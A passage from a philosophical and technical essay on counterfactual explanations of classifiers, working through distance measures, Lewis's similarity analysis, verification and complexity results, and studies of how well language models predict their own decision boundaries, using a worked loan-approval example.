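Kuhl and colleagues define plausible counterfactuals in this way, by requiring the usual search to return a result from a set of plausible inputs. P and d can also reflect causal relations. For Ana, P contains the points she can reach through a raise, such as (45, 12.5), and d is the size of the raise. Whatever d and P are, the earlier proof still holds for the permitted inputs in the ball, so F's predictions determine which of them are flips.

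The reply works when the person asking has specified the distance and the permitted inputs exactly. If Ana asks which inputs within 6 of hers under the adding-up rule would get approval, no fact about other borrowers or her spending habits could change the list. She may later wish she had asked something else, but that doesn't make the answer incomplete.

It looks merely verbal when she describes what she wants instead. Suppose she asks, "What is the smallest raise that would get me this loan?" She understands her question without knowing how her debt would respond to a raise. When she finds out that it would fall by 500 dollars for every extra thousand she earns, she learns part of the answer to the same question. One can record this fact under "distance" or "permitted inputs", but someone still has to find it out, and examining F won't help. Räz counts a fact as relevant if it helps to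 settle which inputs belong in the answer, so the causal relation is relevant by his own standard. He also arrived at the flip question by starting with a person who wanted to change the decision with the least *effort*, and how much effort a change takes depends on the world.

So it is still true that every answer must draw on the boundary, but the stronger claim that nothing outside F is relevant holds only for questions that specify an exact distance and an exact set of inputs. Facts about data support can also be relevant when the set of inputs is not exact. For example, "Which people like me would get a loan?" may be about real people, and only data about borrowers can show who they are.

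Questions about the true outcome are different. "What would make me more likely to repay?" doesn't involve F, whatever distance and permitted inputs one chooses. The change of question is more than verbal here, because the new question is about Ana's future and not the bank's prediction. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2022) similarly distinguishes explaining a model from explaining what it models. For example, a patient may want to know which body weight would have led to a lower *predicted* risk of a stroke, or may want to know how to avoid having one.

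Someone can also ask which actions would improve both the prediction and the true outcome. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup proposed recommending only such actions. This would rule out Ana's secret loan from her brother, which makes her no more likely to repay. It would also rule out an action that made her more likely to repay without improving F's prediction.

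## Whether a vague notion of distance leaves the answer open

Räz allows "close" to be vague because he thinks that F's boundary is relevant on any reasonable reading of the word. But people who read it differently can ask the same question about the same applicant and get different flips. How much of the answer is fixed before anyone defines "close" exactly?

### Lewis on similarity

Philosophers faced the same difficulty with ordinary counterfactuals. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis analysed them by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On his analysis, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world where both happen is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A happens without C.

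Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals doesn't assign weights to the many respects in which worlds can resemble each other. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, counts this as a virtue, because counterfactuals are themselves vague and people resolve the vagueness differently in different contexts. He thinks it is right to say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. The atom bomb answer keeps the weapons of the Korean War fixed, while the catapult answer keeps what Caesar knew fixed.

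Some respects of similarity may have no weight. For example, the ratio of vowels to consonants doesn't matter when people compare Wittgenstein's writings with Heidegger's. A respect that people care about deeply can also have little weight. Kit Fine objected that Lewis's analysis gives the wrong result for "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", because a world in which the signal fails and nobody dies seems much more like ours than one with a nuclear holocaust.

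Lewis replied that offhand judgements of similarity are a poor guide here. He started from counterfactuals that people accept and looked for a ranking that makes them true. His ranking puts avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law first, keeping as much of history as possible *exactly* the same second, and avoiding small violations third. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. So a world where a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain and the war follows lawfully is closer than one where another small violation stops the signal. Lewis added that this ranking still leaves plenty of vagueness.

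The missing weights are a smaller problem for the theory than they may seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and didn't originally mean to say when particular ones are true. *Ordering Semantics* says that the theories of Robert Stalnaker, Lewis and John Pollock differ on, among other things, how context and practice determine the ordering of worlds.

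Lewis's method for finding the weights doesn't carry over to classifiers. F alone determines whether the bank would have approved an applicant whose figures are all specified. "With an income of 50 and a debt of 15, I would have got the loan" is true however far away that input is, so it can't help anyone choose a distance. Distance matters only for counterfactuals that leave some figures open, such as "If the bank had approved my application, my debt would have been lower." People are probably no surer of such a sentence than of what counts as close.

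### From worlds to inputs

Wachter and colleagues write that a "closest possible world" is implicit in their definition of a counterfactual explanation. They don't say which measure of closeness is best, and they note that philosophers have long debated this without agreeing. They think the choice should depend on the case, including what the person can do, which variables can change, and what the law requires the company to disclose. They also advise giving people several counterfactuals, which makes the lack of an agreed measure less serious because each one can reflect a different choice of nearby world.

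In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) make the connection with Lewis exact by treating each input as a possible world and replacing similarity with a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a change. Under any norm, only the absence of change has length 0, halving a change halves its length, and two changes together are never longer than the sum of their lengths. The distance between two inputs is the length of the change from one to the other.

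In their example, a bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got a loan if she had earned €100,000. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a counterfactual is true exactly when there is a change that produces the new prediction and no closer input with the same new values also gets that prediction. Most of their results use yes-or-no features and measure distance by counting how many differ. This assumes that the features include every causally relevant factor and are independent of one another, and they admit that both assumptions are typically false.

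Comparing inputs instead of worlds also removes much of the vagueness. Lewis's worlds contain everything, including the applicant's job, health and family, while an input contains only what the bank records. In the loan model, similarity depends only on income and debt, so the only remaining choice is how to weigh them.

### Five distances for one applicant

For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, let a be the change in income and b the change in debt, both in thousands of dollars. The bank approves if a − 2b is at least 10. Here are five ways to measure the change:

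- **Summed changes:** add the sizes of a and b, ignoring their signs. This is the adding-up rule.
- **Straight-line distance:** √(a² + b²), the length one would measure with a ruler on the plane of incomes and debts.
- **Largest single change:** take the size of a or of b, whichever is larger.
- **Scaled sum:** divide each change by the typical spread of that figure in the bank's records before adding. With spreads of 10 for income and 2 for debt, a raise of 10 counts as much as paying off 2.
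- **Mahalanobis distance:** take into account how the figures vary together as well as how much each one varies.

The Mahalanobis distance needs the variance of each figure, which is the square of its spread, and their covariance, which is positive when high incomes tend to go with high debts. Suppose that in another bank's records the variances are 100 and 64 and the covariance is 60. The distance is then

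√((64a² − 120ab + 100b²) / 2800)

The term −120ab makes a change shorter if income and debt move in the same direction, and longer if they move in opposite directions.

| Distance | Nearest flip (income, debt) | How far away it is |
|---|---|---|
| Summed changes | (40, 10) | 5 |
| Straight line | (42, 11) | 4.47 |
| Largest single change | (43.3, 11.7) | 3.33 |
| Scaled sum | (50, 15) | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | (38.3, 9.1) | 0.93 |

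The last column isn't comparable between rows, because each distance has its own scale.

If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest point changes only the debt, since each thousand dollars of debt moves the score by 2 points and each thousand of income moves it by 1. If distance is the length of a straight line, the shortest line to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so it lowers the debt by twice as much as it raises the income. If only the largest change counts, the applicant can change both figures by the same amount at no extra distance. Together they move the score by 3 points per thousand dollars, so changing each by 3.33 thousand moves it by 10. If distance is the scaled sum, one unit of change in income moves the score by 10 points and one unit in debt moves it by only 4, so the nearest point changes only the income. This result depends on the spreads. Once the spread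 of debts exceeds 5, changing only the debt gives the nearest point, so with a spread of 8, as in the Mahalanobis example, (40, 10) would again be nearest.

The nearest flip under the Mahalanobis distance has a lower income than the applicant's. It changes both income and debt by more than (40, 10) does, but its distance is slightly smaller, 0.93 rather than 0.94. This is because people with small debts usually earn less in these records, so a lower debt is less unusual if income falls too. The flip makes little sense as advice, since nobody needs to earn less to get this loan. It makes more sense as a description of which approved applicant would differ from this one in the most ordinary way.

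### Why the nearest flip lies on the boundary

All five of these flips lie on the line where income equals twice the debt plus 20. A short proof shows that such flips lie on the boundary for every norm, whatever the boundary's shape and the number of inputs.

Suppose z is a flip but doesn't lie on the boundary. Then F gives every input in some small region around z the same prediction as z. Now move from z a little of the way back towards the original input x, to the point

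z′ = x + (1 − t)(z − x)

where t is a small positive number. If t is small enough, z′ is still in that region, so it is also a flip. The change from x to z′ is the change from x to z multiplied by (1 − t), and under any norm its length shrinks by the same factor. So z′ is a closer flip than z, which means that z wasn't the nearest. Any nearest flip must therefore lie on the boundary.

For example, the bank would approve an income of 44 with a debt of 10, which scores 4. Moving a tenth of the way back toward the original input gives an income of 43.6 and a debt of 10.5. The score is then 2.6, which is still enough for approval, and the change is a tenth shorter under every norm.

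This is good support for Räz's claim that the boundary is relevant even if "close" isn't exact. But it doesn't show where on the boundary the nearest flip is. When a boundary is straight, every point on it is the nearest flip under some norm. For example, an income of 200 with a debt of 90 is nearest under the Mahalanobis distance with variances of 2,564 and 563.5 and a covariance of 1,202. In such records, income and debt have an almost perfect positive correlation, so a joint increase hardly counts as a change. Räz speaks only of reasonable readings of "close", but F doesn't determine which norms are reasonable.

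The proof requires that moving an input straight back towards x always brings it closer, which fails if distance is the number of features changed. An income of 100 with a debt of 15 is then as near as an income of 50 with the same debt, since both change one feature. The ball of radius 1 then contains every input that shares the applicant's income or debt, however extreme the other figure is. A new rule against incomes above 200 would therefore change the answer even at this radius.

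There must also be inputs between x and z. If the bank rounds all figures to whole thousands and distance is the largest change in any figure, the nearest flip is at distance 4. An income of 44 with a debt of 11 is one such flip, and its score of 2 puts it past the boundary rather than on it. Yes-or-no features have no intermediate values.

Sometimes there is no nearest flip. If the bank required a score *above* 0, the points on the line would be refusals, and for every flip there would be another slightly closer to the line. Lewis's definition can handle this because it requires only that some world where A and C are both true be closer than every world where A is true and C is false, not that there be a closest world.

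The claim that the boundary matters therefore holds even if we don't know the radius or which norm someone has in mind. The claim is weaker if distance is measured by counting changed features. F still determines which inputs are flips, but its behaviour far from the applicant can matter as much as its behaviour nearby.

### What every admissible distance agrees on

If someone hasn't said exactly what "close" means, one can treat the word as standing for every distance that the context doesn't rule out, called the admissible distances. A claim is settled if it is true on all of them or false on all of them, and otherwise open. Philosophers treat other vague words similarly. For example, someone two metres tall counts as tall wherever one draws the line, but whether someone 1.78 metres tall does may depend on the line.

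Suppose the five distances in the table are the admissible ones. Claims about the applicant then sort as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bank would approve an income of 40 with a debt of 10 | True, whatever the distance |
| The nearest flip lies on the boundary | True on all five |
| With the debt unchanged, the nearest flip has an income of 50 | True on all five |
| With the income unchanged, the nearest flip has a debt of 10 | True on all five |
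| The nearest flip has a lower debt | Open: true on four, false on the scaled sum |
| The nearest flip has a higher income | Open: true on three |
| The nearest flip is (40, 10) | Open: true only on summed changes |

The two claims about changing a single figure are especially useful, since they don't depend on the choice of norm. If only income may change, every norm ranks the possible incomes in the same order, because doubling a change doubles its length. The vagueness matters only when someone has to weigh a change in one figure against a change in another. A bank could therefore tell the applicant what income would have been enough with the same debt, and what debt would have been enough with the same income, but it would need to choose a norm to say which change is smaller.

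The radius can be vague too. Suppose everyone agrees to sum the changes, but "close" could mean within any distance from 6 to 12. Then (40, 10), at a distance of 5, definitely belongs in the answer, (60, 15), at a distance of 20, definitely doesn't, and (50, 15), at a distance of 10, is a borderline case. If "close" could also mean within 4, then whether there is any close flip at all would be open.

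The earlier proof that only F's predictions inside the ball matter extends to this case. Suppose two predictors agree on every input that lies in at least one of the balls "close" might refer to. Then the question has the same answer for both under each possible distance and radius, so the same claims are settled and the same ones are open. A vague question therefore still has a definite set of relevant facts about F, though the set may be larger than for an exact question.

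It may be unclear which distances are admissible. For example, someone may doubt whether the Mahalanobis distance is, because the nearest flip under it has a lower income. This doubt doesn't affect claims that hold for every norm, such as the one about the boundary. The claim that the nearest flip has a lower debt depends more on which distances are admitted, since excluding the scaled sum would settle it.

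The applicant can also reduce the set by saying more. If they consider earning 10 more a smaller change than paying off 5 of debt, only the scaled sum remains of the distances in the table, and the nearest flip is (50, 15). This required no new fact about F, because the applicant's question was what had been unclear, and Räz seems to be right on this point.

Even with five different nearest flips, the question limits its answer to facts about where F changes its prediction. This is a reply to an opponent who could object that five different flips don't limit the answer very much.

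### Distances that come from data or costs

The scaled sum and the Mahalanobis distance depend on the bank's records, which aren't part of F. This dependence is easy to see in the Gower distance, another common choice. For numbers, it divides each change by the range of that figure in those records, then averages over all figures.

Suppose incomes in the records run from 20 to 200 and debts from 0 to 100. Raising the income by 10 then has a Gower distance of (10/180)/2, or about 0.028, and lowering the debt by 5 has a distance of (5/100)/2 = 0.025, so the nearest flip is (40, 10). If another applicant with an income of 420 is added to the records, the range of incomes grows to 400 and the distance for raising the income falls to 0.0125. The nearest flip is then (50, 15), even though F and the first applicant's figures haven't changed.

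Distances that need no data, such as summed changes, depend instead on the units of measurement. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, paying off 5,000 dollars would count as 50, while earning 10,000 more would still count as 10. The nearest flip would again be (50, 15), although the bank would treat every person as before. Using no data therefore doesn't make a distance neutral, because choosing units already involves a judgement about how much a thousand dollars of debt matters compared with a thousand dollars of income. Dividing by a spread or a range removes the dependence on units, which is a good reason to do it.

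The effort each change takes raises the same problem. If paying off a thousand dollars takes the applicant three times as much effort as earning a thousand more, the flip at (40, 10) takes 15 units of effort and the flip at (50, 15) takes 10. The applicant may not know in advance how much effort each change takes, for example because the loan contract contains a fee for early repayment.

As with Ana's raise, whether this counts against Räz depends on how the applicant specifies the question. If the applicant says, "Count 10 of income as equal to 2 of debt", the numbers are part of the question, wherever they came from. If the applicant says, "Go by what is usual among your customers", the answer depends partly on facts about the customers, which lie outside F.

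A distance can even depend on M. If we measure closeness by how similar two inputs are inside a neural network, two networks with the same predictor can have different nearest flips, because the distances between the same inputs may differ from one network to the other. Knowing F completely would then not be enough to find the nearest flip.

### What the axioms rule out

One might hope to prove that one way of choosing counterfactuals is right. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine properties that a method for producing counterfactuals could have. The paper considers classifiers with finitely many features, each with finitely many possible values. A method takes a classifier and an input and returns a set of explanations, each consisting of values for some of the features.

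Their impossibility theorem identifies seven combinations of these properties that no method can have. Some of these conflicts are obvious. For example, a method can't always return an explanation, use only values that the input already has, and guarantee that putting these values into the input changes the prediction, since the input would stay the same.

Another combination of conditions requires a method to always return an explanation, to use only new values, and to guarantee that every input with those values gets a different prediction from the original. Suppose a bank asks two yes-or-no questions and approves only people who answer yes to exactly one. It refuses an applicant who answers no to both. Changing just one answer to yes would lead to approval, but that yes alone doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank refuses people who answer yes to both. Changing both answers would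 also lead to refusal, so no method can meet all three conditions for this bank.

None of the nine properties involves distance, so the theorem doesn't show that all distances are flawed or that one is better than another. Amgoud and Cooper show that methods which select the closest flips all belong to the same family and differ only in the distance they use. They also define a method that returns every flip within a chosen threshold, which they connect with Lewis's idea that the change must be small. This method answers the flip question for an exact distance and radius. If there are no flips within that radius, it returns no explanation, but then "none" is the correct answer.

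Some of the explanations Amgoud and Cooper describe need no distance. In their example, a classifier decides where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity. On a mild day, it chooses the mountains for a friend whose favourite activity is climbing. Any other weather would have changed this decision, and so would any other activity. Amgoud and Cooper call such facts necessary reasons and think they suit people's preference for short explanations. But these reasons don't always exist. Our applicant has none, because the bank would also refuse them with an income of 30, a debt of 20, or both.

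They also find that, even with an exact distance, it can be much harder to establish that a flip is the nearest than that it is a flip. For a classifier given by a known formula over yes-or-no features, it is easy to check that an altered input gets a different prediction. But checking that no other flip is closer is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

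### Distances in current practice

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard distance. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) report in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often fall back on general-purpose measures such as summed changes, straight-line distance, Gower distance or mixtures of these, while acknowledging the limitations of these measures. A realistic distance would have to suit the particular field, and constructing one remains an open problem.

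The weights in a mixture can decide the result. One formula that Sokol and colleagues describe combines a distance d with the share of features that have changed:

λ·d + (1 − λ)·(share of features changed)

Let d be the straight-line distance. If λ is 0.6, the total is about 3.08 for (42, 11), which changes both features, and 3.2 for (40, 10), which changes one, so (42, 11) is nearest. If λ is 0.4, the totals are about 2.39 and 2.3, so (40, 10) is nearest. The nearest flip switches between these points when λ is roughly 0.49. In both cases it lies on the boundary, because moving back towards the applicant shortens d and never increases the number of changed features.

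The choice of distance also affects how researchers compare methods. Suppose one program gives our applicant the flip (40, 10) and another gives (50, 15). If a researcher sums the changes, the first program's flip is closer, at a distance of 5 rather than 10. With the scaled sum, the second program's flip is closer, at 1 rather than 2.5. Both flips are genuine, so the programs' ranking depends on which distance the researcher uses. Sokol and colleagues warn that results can be highly misleading when researchers use the same flawed distance to find counterfactuals and to evaluate them.

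The disagreement extends beyond distance to how explanations should be evaluated. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications on automatic ways of evaluating explanations of AI systems. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and concluded that the field has no consensus on which measures to use. An earlier review they list found 66 measures for counterfactuals alone.

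### Uncertainty in place of distance

Sokol and colleagues propose relying on uncertainty instead, which they separate into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as whether borrowers with identical figures will repay. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and collecting more usually reduces it. They estimate both by training an ensemble of models and comparing their predictions.

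They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for two classes is 0 when a prediction is certain and 1 when it is fifty-fifty. The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. For example, if two models both give an applicant a 50 percent chance of repaying, the total is 1 and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives 90 percent and the other 10, the average is still 50 percent and the total is still 1. But each model's entropy is about 0.47, so the epistemic part is about 0.53.

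The search starts at the original input and moves towards inputs that are likely to belong to the desired class, while keeping epistemic uncertainty low. Once the probability of the desired class reaches 50 percent, the search also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. The inputs it finds should therefore resemble real cases and not be easily confused with the original class.

Sokol and colleagues tested the method on nine tabular data sets, with ensembles of 20 small neural networks, and compared it with four existing methods. The version that used only uncertainty was better at producing inputs that got the desired prediction and were clearly distinguishable from the other class. But it did poorly on staying close to the original input, changing few features, and giving similar answers to similar people. They then added the summed and straight-line distances to a second version, which improved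 closeness and consistency but did slightly worse where the first version had been strong.

Uncertainty can't replace distance. Sokol and colleagues tried to express closeness by looking for flips with high total uncertainty, because a flip just across the boundary should be uncertain. This did badly in their tests. Inputs near the boundary tend to be uncertain wherever they are, so an income of 200 with a debt of 90 could be just as uncertain as (40, 10). High uncertainty therefore doesn't show whether an input near the boundary is also near the applicant, which is what the applicant wants to know. Even the version without an explicit distance needs one to define the small ball around each candidate over which it averages uncertainty.

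The proposal also uses information beyond F. In the example of the two models, both ensembles give an average prediction of 50 percent, but only one has epistemic uncertainty. Two systems with the same predictor can therefore differ in their uncertainty, depending on the data and the kind of model their developers assumed. Someone who wants a flip that is likely to survive retraining has good reason to ask for this information, but whether an input is a flip doesn't depend on it.

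## Whether an answer can be right without information about the predictor

A bank clerk who has never seen the formula might tell our applicant, who earns 40 and owes 15, that a debt of 10 would have been low enough. The clerk would be right only by luck. This doesn't count against Räz, who is concerned with what makes an answer right, and this one is right because F approves (40, 10). But the applicant has no reason to rely on a guess. Knowing that an answer is right requires information about F, and the amount needed depends on what the answer claims.

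### Checking a flip and ruling out closer ones

A person who knows nothing about the formula can check the claim "The bank would have approved a debt of 10" with a single query, by entering an income of 40 and a debt of 10 into the bank's program and looking at the result. The claim "No smaller change would have been enough" is about every closer input, and there are infinitely many of those if incomes and debts can take any value.

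No finite number of queries can establish the second claim without assumptions about F. Suppose someone tries n inputs near the applicant's and the bank refuses them all. For any other nearby input z, a small enough circle around z leaves out all n inputs. A predictor G could approve everything inside that circle and agree with F everywhere else. All n queries would give the same results for F and G, but G has a flip at z. For example, someone who tried only incomes in whole thousands of dollars would miss a rule that approves every income between $40,400 and $40,600.

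Real incomes and debts come in dollars and cents, so the number of inputs is finite but large. The nearest flip by straight-line distance is about $4,470 away, and roughly 63 million whole-dollar combinations of income and debt are closer. Adding a third whole-dollar figure would raise that number to about 375 billion.

### Limits on how fast the score can change

Knowing something about the model's structure can replace all these queries. If income changes by a and debt by b, the loan score changes by a − 2b. This is never more than √5 times the straight-line distance √(a² + b²), because √5 is the length of the weight vector (1, −2). The applicant's score is −10, so no flip can be nearer than 10/√5 ≈ 4.47. The flip at (42, 11) is exactly that far away, so two queries and the number √5 are enough to prove that it is the nearest.

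More generally, if the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, there is no flip nearer than the size of the score divided by L. An overestimate of L still gives a correct bound, but a weaker one. Someone who knew only that the score changes by at most 5 points per unit could rule out flips nearer than 2, but not flips between 2 and 4.47.

Further queries can narrow such a gap. Suppose only income may change, and the applicant knows that a $1,000 change in income moves the score by at most 2 points (the actual figure is 1). The score of −10 at $40,000 rules out approval below $45,000. A query at $45,000 returns −5, which rules out approval below $47,500, and a query at $47,500 rules it out below $48,750. Each query halves the distance to the true limit of $50,000. After ten scores, including the original one, the remaining gap is less than ten dollars.

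The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* calculates that it grows exponentially for a related task, finding out whether a group of features affects a model's output at all. The method tries random values near the current ones and reports an effect if the output ever moves by more than a set amount. It never reports an effect that isn't there, and each query makes it less likely to miss one. For 10 features and a model with L = 1, the method needs roughly 20,000 queries to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that a 5 percent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 percent.

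Queries alone can't establish L either, since a score could always jump between the inputs someone has tried. The bank's developers can calculate L from the parameters. They would be using a fact about M to prove something about F, although the parameters wouldn't appear in the answer.

Some useful assumptions concern F itself. Suppose the bank guarantees that a higher income or a lower debt never turns an approval into a refusal. Then a single refusal at (43.3, 11.7) shows that the bank also refuses everyone who earns less and owes more. If distance is the largest single change, this proves without using any score that no flip is within 3.3 of our applicant.

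### Searching a neural network for closer flips

Neural networks have no simple formula for the nearest input that changes the prediction, but a verification program can sometimes prove that no such input lies within a given distance. Many networks consist of ReLU units, and once we know which units output 0, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. With 50 units there can be more than 10^15 combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, so verification programs try to rule out large groups of them at once.

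*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses such a program to produce explanations. The program checks whether any change of at most ε to certain features could alter the network's prediction. It either proves that none could or returns a flip, an input for which the prediction differs. The method depends on the program being sound, meaning that it never reports a proof when a flip exists.

VERIX goes through the features one at a time. In the loan model, let ε be 4 and start with income. Even with an income of 44 the score would be −6, so VERIX classes income as irrelevant. It then lets debt vary as well. An income of 44 with a debt of 11 scores 2, so VERIX puts debt into the explanation and returns a flip such as (44, 11). If VERIX had started with debt, it would have classed debt as irrelevant, because a debt of 11 alone scores −2, and put income into the explanation. So the features in the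 explanation depend on the order of the search, although (44, 11) is a flip whatever the order. Wu and colleagues choose the order with a rule of thumb based on how sensitive the network is to each feature.

The program isn't guaranteed to return the *nearest* flip, but we can approximate its distance by repeating the query with different values of ε. For our applicant, there is no flip with ε at 3, but there is one with ε at 4. We would next try 3.5, then 3.25, and so on towards the true value of 3.33.

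### How hard the smallest change is to find

Even complete access to a model may not be enough in practice. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction in different kinds of classifier. The classifiers have yes-or-no features, and distance is the number of features that change, so the problem is to decide whether changing at most k features could change the prediction.

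For a linear model, we can quickly find the fewest changes that would flip a prediction by taking the largest gains first, without trying every combination. Suppose a bank gives 4 points for a permanent job, 3 for owning a home and 2 for having savings, subtracts 3 for another loan, and approves at 5 points. An applicant with savings and another loan, but no permanent job or home, has −1 point and needs 6 more. A job would add 4 points, a home 3, and getting rid of the other loan 3. No single change is enough, but the two largest gains add up to 7 points, so the applicant needs two changes.

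Decision trees also allow a fast method, which works backwards from the end of each branch. Each split adds one change if the route departs from the applicant's actual answer, and none otherwise. At every split, the program keeps the route that reaches a different prediction with fewer changes. Barceló and colleagues prove that this method also works for a more general class of diagrams in which branches can rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice.

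For networks of ReLU units, deciding whether a change of a given size can flip the output is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve such problems quickly in every case. The proof shows that a fast method for networks would also quickly solve a hard puzzle about graphs. An example of the puzzle is to post guards at as few of a town's junctions as possible so that every road has a guard on at least one end. A network can be built with a yes-or-no input for each junction that outputs "yes" only if every road has a guard. If the starting input has no guards, the smallest change that flips the output gives the solution to the puzzle.

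Related questions about neural networks are no easier to answer. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports the same pattern for the largest change that would leave the prediction unchanged, as in "even if you had owned a home, the bank would have refused". *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that when explanations are restricted to realistic inputs, most of the difficulty still comes from interpreting the neural network, for a broad family of questions.

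These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to search. Still, they show that although complete knowledge of F entails every nearby flip, as Räz points out, working out those flips may take impractically long. If a small tree and a large network compute the same predictor, the applicant's question has the same answer for both, but a bank that uses the tree can find that answer much more easily.

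### Seven language models and their own predictions

A language model can answer the flip question without any search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how often such answers are right, using seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

Each model acted as a classifier for three tasks, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Every feature had a limited list of values, and each model gave a prediction for every combination, so the researchers knew F at every point on each grid and could look up the true nearest flip. The accuracy of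 the predictions didn't matter, because the researchers compared each model's answers only with its own predictions.

After each prediction, they asked the model to revise the case so that the model would have given the other answer. In a separate version, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained how to calculate the Gower distance, and said that the revised case should fall just across the model's decision boundary. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from their results.

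| Task | Number of cases | Revision changes the prediction: any / smallest | Revision is a nearest flip: any / smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,920 | 97.1% / 36.3% | 8.5% / 18.1% |
| House prices | 1,600 | 95.6% / 19.6% | 0.04% / 12.4% |
| Heart disease | 1,936 | 97.9% / 27.1% | 0.1% / 14.4% |

Across all tasks, the models found an exact nearest flip in 2.89% of cases when asked for any revision and in 14.9% when asked for the smallest. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

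The high success rate for revisions of any size doesn't require much information about the boundary. Someone who expects large houses to be expensive can propose the largest one on the list, and o3 did so in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price above $1.5 million. On average, its revisions overshot the nearest flip by 16% of the grid's full span for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease.

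When asked for the smallest revision that would change the prediction, the models usually changed too little. The revisions that succeeded were close to the nearest flip, with o3 overshooting by an average of only 1 or 2% of the span. This average excludes the failed revisions, and a very small edit can succeed only if the original case was already near the boundary, so the average isn't evidence that the models located the boundary well.

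### What could explain the misses

Mayne and colleagues checked several other explanations for these results, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B:

- **The choice of distance.** They tried three alternatives to the Gower distance, including one based on how similar the descriptions of two cases are in meaning. With all four distances, every revision of unrestricted size changed the prediction, but only 12 to 15% of the "smallest" ones did. They label these results as coming from the house price task, though the Gower figures are identical to those they report for income.
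- **The wording of the request.** Twenty rewordings of each request gave similar results, and none led to revisions that were both successful and small.
- **Randomness.** Letting the models choose their words with more randomness made little difference.
- **An unstable boundary.** If a model's predictions changed whenever someone reworded the question, there would be no definite boundary to find. But with 50 rewordings of the income question, the predictions stayed the same except in a narrow band. Of the revisions that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50.

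Trouble with arithmetic can't explain all the failures either. In 1,000 multiple-choice questions about which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was always right and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time. The other four models were right 58 to 72% of the time, so arithmetic may have limited them.

The most suggestive evidence comes from the text that one of the DeepSeek models generated while working on its answers. In the 30 examples the researchers read, the model compared distances correctly but discussed what generally makes houses expensive, not how it would answer the revised case. When they told it to propose at least five revisions and predict its own answer to each, the share of revisions that changed the prediction rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the overshoot also increased slightly. The generated text is weaker evidence than the grids because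 it may not reflect how a model arrives at its output.

The models gave wrong answers even though the same system computes F. A system can compute a function for one input without having a description of the function's boundary, just as a bank's program can score applicants without storing a list of the nearby changes that would flip its decisions. The researchers found the nearest flip by using a program to put every case on the grid to the models separately, and the models could have found it the same way. They lacked information about F in a form they could use when writing the explanation.

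The experiment's tasks are artificial and have only two to four features, although the researchers expect models to do worse with more. They didn't systematically measure how well the models can predict their own answers, and they leave open whether poor self-prediction is a fundamental limitation. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the grid test with models released in 2026, so it isn't clear whether current systems do better.

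In the closest follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the older LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, then edited the texts to change their own predictions. The share of edits that succeeded was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest model was already large, and nearly all of its unrestricted revisions succeeded.

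Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the words behind a prediction before editing them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as relevant, but they changed the prediction no more reliably, and often less reliably. An explanation can therefore look better to a human reader without being a better guide to F. The study measured how close each edit was to the original text. It didn't measure whether a closer flip existed, because nobody can list every possible film review. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' self-explanations help people predict their behaviour. That could be true even if the models rarely find the nearest flip.

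### Attributions that depend on a distant baseline

Feature attributions can give wrong answers even when they are calculated correctly from the predictor. The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's share depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

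Suppose three banks consider only income and approve at a score of 0. The baseline applicant earns 60, and our applicant earns 40.

| Bank | Score at 40 | Score at 60 | Share assigned to income | What happens between 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 10 | −20 | The score rises steadily, and approval starts at 50 |
| B | −10 | 10 | −20 | The score falls until 45, then rises, and approval starts at 54 |
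| C | −10 | −10 | 0 | The bank approves incomes from 48 to 56 and refuses the rest |

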